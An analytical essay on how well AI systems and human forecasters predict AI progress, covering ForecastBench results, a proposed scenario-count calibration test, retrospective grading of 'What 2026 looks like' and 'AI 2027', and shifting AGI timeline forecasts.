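The quality of scenarios written by language models would depend on how well the models forecast. By late 2026, the best AI systems were close to the best human forecasters on short-term questions, though how close was in dispute.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and people on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. FRI's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points and projected parity for November 2026. In July, FRI published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. FRI could not rule out that superforecasters and a system from the company Cassi AI were equally accurate (p = 0.41), and it thought the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

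Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024. FRI adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions, but the adjustment becomes less reliable as that round gets older. FRI planned a new human round for fall 2026. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer. Earlier in 2026, the company reported in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that superforecasters scored about 0.039 on questions from prediction markets, against 0.059 for the best AI. It also reported that three of four Google DeepMind models that had passed the superforecasters in March had fallen behind them by April, as more questions resolved.

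Another weakness of market questions is that forecasters can see the market's price and copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked whether any of 527 ForecastBench entrants beat that price. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026, standard models on Metaculus were approaching the average of all the site's users but were far behind its professional forecasters. The comparison left out systems built specially for forecasting.

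Most of these results concern accuracy, and there is less evidence about calibration. In two quarterly Metaculus tournaments, adjusting AI systems' probabilities on yes-or-no questions to correct for past errors improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on average. The gain was small but very unlikely to be due to chance, so the raw probabilities were at least slightly miscalibrated. A perfect record on next quarter's questions would not show how well the systems forecast the state of AI in 2035.

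### A test of story counts

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that counts how often events occur across many generated stories and scores those shares as probabilities on a large set of questions. *SocietyBench* (2026) comes close, but it scores probabilities that the model states rather than shares counted across stories. It gives the model a real timeline with changed names and dates, so that the model can't easily recall what happened next, then asks for the probability of later events. *Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting* (2026) has models produce many short hypotheses and rewrites the true outcome in the same style, which could help match stories with events.

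Researchers could run the missing test on about 300 yes-or-no questions about the next six months. They would decide in advance how to settle each question. Because the events haven't happened yet, no answer could be in the training data. A model would read a news summary and write 200 stories about those six months. The prompt shouldn't mention the questions, because asking about a war makes a story about war more likely.

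Many stories would then leave most questions open, so after finishing each story, the model could answer all 300 questions as if it were a historian in that story's world. People who didn't know the real outcomes would check a sample of the answers against the stories. The forecast for each question would be the share of stories for which the model answered "yes".

With 200 stories, sampling error would be at most about 3.5 percentage points. If 50 questions received forecasts near 80% and their outcomes were independent, the observed frequency would have a typical error of about 6 points, which is small enough to detect severe overconfidence. The researchers should also ask the same model for direct probabilities. If story counts scored no better, there would be little reason to write 200 stories just to get a forecast.

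They could use half the questions to correct the shares, as weather services do, and the other half to test the correction. But a correction can't restore distinctions that narrowing has removed. In the formula above, with γ = 10 and only two possible stories, an event with a base probability of 60% would appear in about 197 of 200 stories and one with 95% would appear in all 200, so the counts would barely distinguish them.

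Some checks can be run before the outcomes are known. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent with each other, including for stock returns several years ahead. Counts from a single set of stories pass such tests automatically, because a takeover after a cyberattack can't appear in more stories than a takeover of any kind. A more revealing test would change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the narrator's job, and check whether the proportion of stories with each outcome shifts. Pham and Cunningham's inflation figures changed a great deal when Powell replaced the economist.

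### Who does the writing

Scenario planners may object even if the counts are calibrated. After Forethought, a research organization, suggested using AI for "scenario planning on tap", a commenter with experience in the field replied that much of the value comes from getting the right people into a room to think about the future. Officials who only read the results might lose the skill of imagining futures and feel less connection to future generations. They might also consider fewer options, because the people with relevant knowledge would no longer take part.

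The reply was that AI tools should help people do more scenario planning, not replace it. The commenter agreed with the aim but wondered whether organizations short of time and money would use the savings for more planning.

The comment offers no measurements, but participants in the 2024 workshop that Eli Lifland helped run also valued the writing highly. The objection is to replacing the exercise, not to using machine-written stories to estimate a probability. A team could write its own scenarios first and then search a few hundred generated ones for events it had missed. This could work even if the shares were wrong, as long as the stories differed from one another.

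## How published AI scenarios have matched events

Two detailed AI scenarios, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) and *AI 2027* (April 2025), are old enough to compare with events. Both got a lot right, but neither gave its events probabilities, so it is hard to judge calibration from their success.

### The 2021 scenario

In 2025 a reader of *What 2026 looks like* spent about an hour grading its claims for 2022 to 2024, relying mostly on intuition and a few quick searches.

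| Year | Claims | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The bottom row is the sum of the yearly rows. The grader's totals, 8 ambiguous and 6 incorrect, leave out two of the 35 claims. The average score was 1.34 on a scale from 0 to 2, lower than the 1.43 the grader reported.

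Of the story's claims, 54% were fully correct, which is impressive for such a detailed story. One of the grader's favorites was a figure of about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations for the largest training run of 2024.

The share of correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Forecasts normally become less accurate the further ahead they look, but the number of claims here is small. If claims for both years had been equally likely to come true, a drop at least this large would have happened by chance about one time in nine.

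The grades also depend on the grader. Kokotajlo wrote that hype about AI would begin to fade in 2024 and that chatbots would gain users more slowly. The grader listed this prediction among the worst misses, while a commenter thought it was exactly right.

### The pace of AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in the story. Something that takes twice as long in reality as in the story scores 50%. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress on the measures they could quantify was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a note from July raised this to about 75%.

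The individual measures varied widely:

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading AI company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals in late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

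The best SWE-bench Verified score was 72% when the scenario came out, and it rose by only 2.5 of the 13 points described in the scenario. OpenAI's valuation took about six months to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion, compared with two months in the scenario.

The overall figure depends on how the measures are combined. According to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged by category, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and got a lower figure.

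A critic on the blog Second Thoughts thought even 65% was too generous, because it mostly reflected things like test scores and data center construction. By the authors' own estimate, AI's speedup of AI software research was only 17% of the predicted level. That matters more than most of the other measures, since the story's events in 2027 depend on AI accelerating its own development. The reply was that revenue had kept growing and since overtaken the scenario. By September 2026, the largest AI company's revenue was about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion in the story.

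In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and got 70 to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. It had removed some old predictions, including mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the improvement since February may come from that change. The authors thought their section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. They considered the mid-2026 section less accurate, because China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story.

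*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier assessment by someone else, was more favorable. It found that events through September 2025 were "roughly one month behind" the scenario. A one-month delay after six months is a pace of about 83%, whereas a pace of 65% would have meant a delay of about two months. The assessment covered only the predictions for the first few months, which it described as the easiest to verify.

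### Ahead of the story in one respect

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up AI progress by about 1.7x, a level the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. They based this figure mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They compared how fast its models had improved on well-specified tasks since October 2025 with how fast they had improved over the previous 19 months. The best estimate was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives

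1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

Both inputs are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the 1.9 could be from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. With 1.4, the same calculation gives only about 1.3x, which would leave a smaller lead to report, if any. Outsiders can't resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

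The five-month lead also applies to only one measure at one company, so it doesn't mean that the rest of the story, such as its account of China, is five months ahead.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The authors' forecasts have changed direction since they published the scenario. The table shows the median dates the AI Futures Project has published for its two lead forecasters. AGI here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the Automated Coder is the milestone from the group's timelines model.

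| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Lifland, Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | — | — |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | — | — |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | — | — |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | — | — | November 2027 | January 2030 |

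In November 2026 the group switched to a harder milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the authors thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI down. They gave AGI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected a Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

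### Sound updating and narrow ranges

Large changes in a forecast aren't necessarily a mistake. If forecasters never changed their minds, they would be ignoring the news. But they shouldn't be able to predict which way they will change. Suppose Ana gives AGI a 40% chance by 2030, and expects next year's models to raise that to 70% or lower it to 30%. For her 40% to make sense, she has to think there is a 25% chance of the rise and a 75% chance of the fall:

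0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%

If she thinks the rise is likelier than that, she should raise her forecast now.

There is also a rule for how much a forecast should move in total. Square each change in the probability, including the last jump to 0% or 100% when the answer is known, and add up the squares. For a forecaster who starts at p and updates correctly, the expected total is

p(1 − p)

For Ana, who starts at 40%, the expected total is 0.24. If she moves to 20% and then to 60%, her squared changes add up to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, and at 60% she should expect another 0.24 before the question resolves. The sum is 0.44, nearly twice what she should have expected at the start. On one question, she may have received surprising news in both directions. If her totals averaged twice the expected figure over many questions, she would be overreacting to news.

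The AI Futures Project's forecasts concern a few closely related milestones, so nobody can confidently apply this test to them. Looking at what caused each change is more useful.

The move toward earlier dates in April 2026 mostly followed new evidence, including what Kokotajlo and colleagues described as an explosion in the popularity of coding agents. Lifland's previous move, from 2031 to 2035, came more from the group's own work, partly from corrections to its first timelines model and partly from early results of the replacement. Forecasters can't know in advance which mistakes they have made, but they can allow for them by giving a wider range of dates. Lifland had tried to allow for mistakes by setting his dates later than the model's.

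The change in November 2026 is the best evidence that a range was too narrow. In August, the group's most aggressive model-based distribution, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November. One 4% event proves little on its own, since someone who correctly gives 20 independent events a 4% chance each has a 56% chance of seeing at least one happen. But this prediction was about the feedback that drives the whole model, and the group responded by looking for what was wrong with it.

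The ranges that Lifland and colleagues gave in August for the Automated Coder had looked wide enough, with Lifland's running to 2070. But a model can give a wide range for a distant date and still give a narrow one for the next three months. Forecasters could therefore check whether their model is overconfident by publishing its predictions for next quarter as well as its date for AGI.

The authors could also have concluded that METR was wrong. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 1.7x speedup a 4% chance. They think an outside evaluator would report one 60% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. After such a report, the probability should be

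0.04 × 60% / (0.04 × 60% + 0.96 × 10%) = 20%

The AI Futures Project moved much further than this toward believing METR. That makes sense if its members never fully trusted the model's unadjusted 4%, but then anyone who read the model's output as the group's real uncertainty would have been misled.

### Why a hit rate isn't calibration

To tell whether Kokotajlo was calibrated in 2021, we would need to know how likely he thought each of the 35 claims was. If he gave them an average probability of 54%, the number of correct claims was what he expected. An average of 90% would mean he was badly overconfident, and an average of 30% would mean he was underconfident. He presented the story as the most plausible path he could think of, which is compatible with any of these averages.

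The pace of *AI 2027* also differs from what its team expected. Scott Alexander thought of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", so events moving at 65 or 75% of its pace were consistent with his view. The story's dates were also earlier than the team's updated forecasts because, as Lifland told AXRP, moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

The claims in a scenario also depend on one another. If an author correctly guesses that companies will spend heavily on AI, then claims about revenue, chips and larger models will tend to come true together. If the correlation between claims is 0.2, the formula for stories that share a source implies that 35 claims provide about as much information as 4.5 independent ones. The typical error in a hit rate of 54% then rises from about 8 percentage points to about 23.

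Graders choose which sentences count as claims, usually after they know what happened. One of the 35 claims was that "the hype is building" in 2022, and it counted as much as the precise figure for the largest training run. The list for *AI 2027* includes a passage on how companies train models to follow a written specification. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged that companies were already doing this when the scenario was published.

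The person who graded the 2021 scenario tried to allow for this by rating each claim's difficulty from 1 (generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any trend). This helps, but it is hard to judge in 2025 how surprising a claim would have seemed in 2021.

Grading vague claims takes even more judgment. In *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that freely available AI models would fade and that the US would keep a lasting advantage through secret methods. By mid-2026, the best free models were only about three to six months behind the leading models. One grader marked the prediction wrong, but it was right if read more narrowly, as a claim that the best models would stay proprietary.

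### Predictions at 80% and 20%

Forecasters can avoid many of these problems by choosing the claims and their probabilities in advance. Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast based on biological anchors, did this in January 2026 in *Hurtling through 2026*. She listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave about 20%. If she was calibrated, AI should be able to do about four of the first five and one of the second five by then.

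Cotra graded them in mid-August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

| Field | Task given about 80% | By August | Task given about 20% | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Yes | Win at *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player | No |
| Organizing | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | No |
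| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Not yet | Make a short film good enough for a festival | Not yet |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | No |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably |

This is close to what a calibrated forecaster would expect with more than four months left, even though Cotra felt that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. But ten predictions are a weak test of calibration. A calibrated forecaster has a 74% chance of getting at least four of the five 80% predictions right, while a forecaster whose "80%" events happen only 60% of the time has a 34% chance.

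The tasks also needed interpretation. AI systems had proved more than a dozen new results by August, but several people told Cotra that the systems couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mainly about the mathematics, so she considered the prediction "beaten in spirit".

Cotra also published ranges for quantities. For example, she gave a 60% chance that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be between $60 billion and $300 billion in December 2026. Someone who publishes many 60% ranges can check whether about 60% of them contain the outcome.

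### A survey with 421 forecasters

The AI 2025 survey asked people to predict AI's progress by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, reviewed the answers of 421 respondents. Most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
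| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

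The respondents were close on several benchmarks, but revenue was nearly double their forecast, and public concern was less than a third of what they predicted. If their medians were well calibrated, outcomes should exceed them about half the time. Five of these seven outcomes did, which could easily be chance.

Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' risks. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but three related questions are far too few to judge anyone's calibration. Nobody could score a fourth question because OpenAI abolished the category it covered.

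Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made short-term forecasts about as accurately as those who expected them later. A year of accurate forecasts therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's long-term dates.

### Almost everyone expected too little

Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by somewhat less, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd considered *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts.

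The biggest surprises were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. In 2025 he also forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but the best score was already 94% by September of that year.

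Todd checked five of his own formal forecasts against the ranges he had given. Three outcomes fell within their ranges or were on course to, and the other two were far above theirs. If these were 80% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would average four out of five outcomes within range, but would get three or fewer about a quarter of the time.

The misses are more worrying because both were in the same direction, but they had a common cause. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and Todd had put his forecasts about halfway between the new trend and the old one. Others probably made the same mistake. If so, hundreds of forecasts that were too slow provide little more evidence than a single observation that the faster trend continued. A forecaster who always expects fast progress would have done well over these 18 months, even if they were no better at predicting when progress will slow down.

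Some forecasts of slow change were right. Todd had expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by this point, and he found none.

### The scenarios people remember

Readers mostly hear about old scenarios that turned out well. Suppose 100 people each write a story about AI, and ten of them have real insight. Each of the ten has a 50% chance of producing a story that looks impressive five years later, and each of the other 90 has a 10% chance. On average, five insightful writers and nine lucky ones succeed. A success therefore raises the chance that a writer has real insight from 10% to about 36%, but luck is still the more likely explanation.

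People still discuss *What 2026 looks like* partly because it proved accurate. Astral Codex Ten began its introduction to *AI 2027* by recalling how accurate the earlier story had been. Finding out how unusual that accuracy was would require grading other AI stories from 2021 by the same rules, including forgotten ones. The future histories from the workshop Kokotajlo ran that year would be a good place to start.

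*AI 2027* was famous before anyone could check its predictions, so it is less likely to have been singled out for being accurate. Its record so far is therefore better evidence of skill than the 2021 story's, even though it has been graded in less detail. But most of the graded events continued trends that were already visible in early 2025. *AI 2027*'s central claim, that AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within about a year, has not yet been tested.
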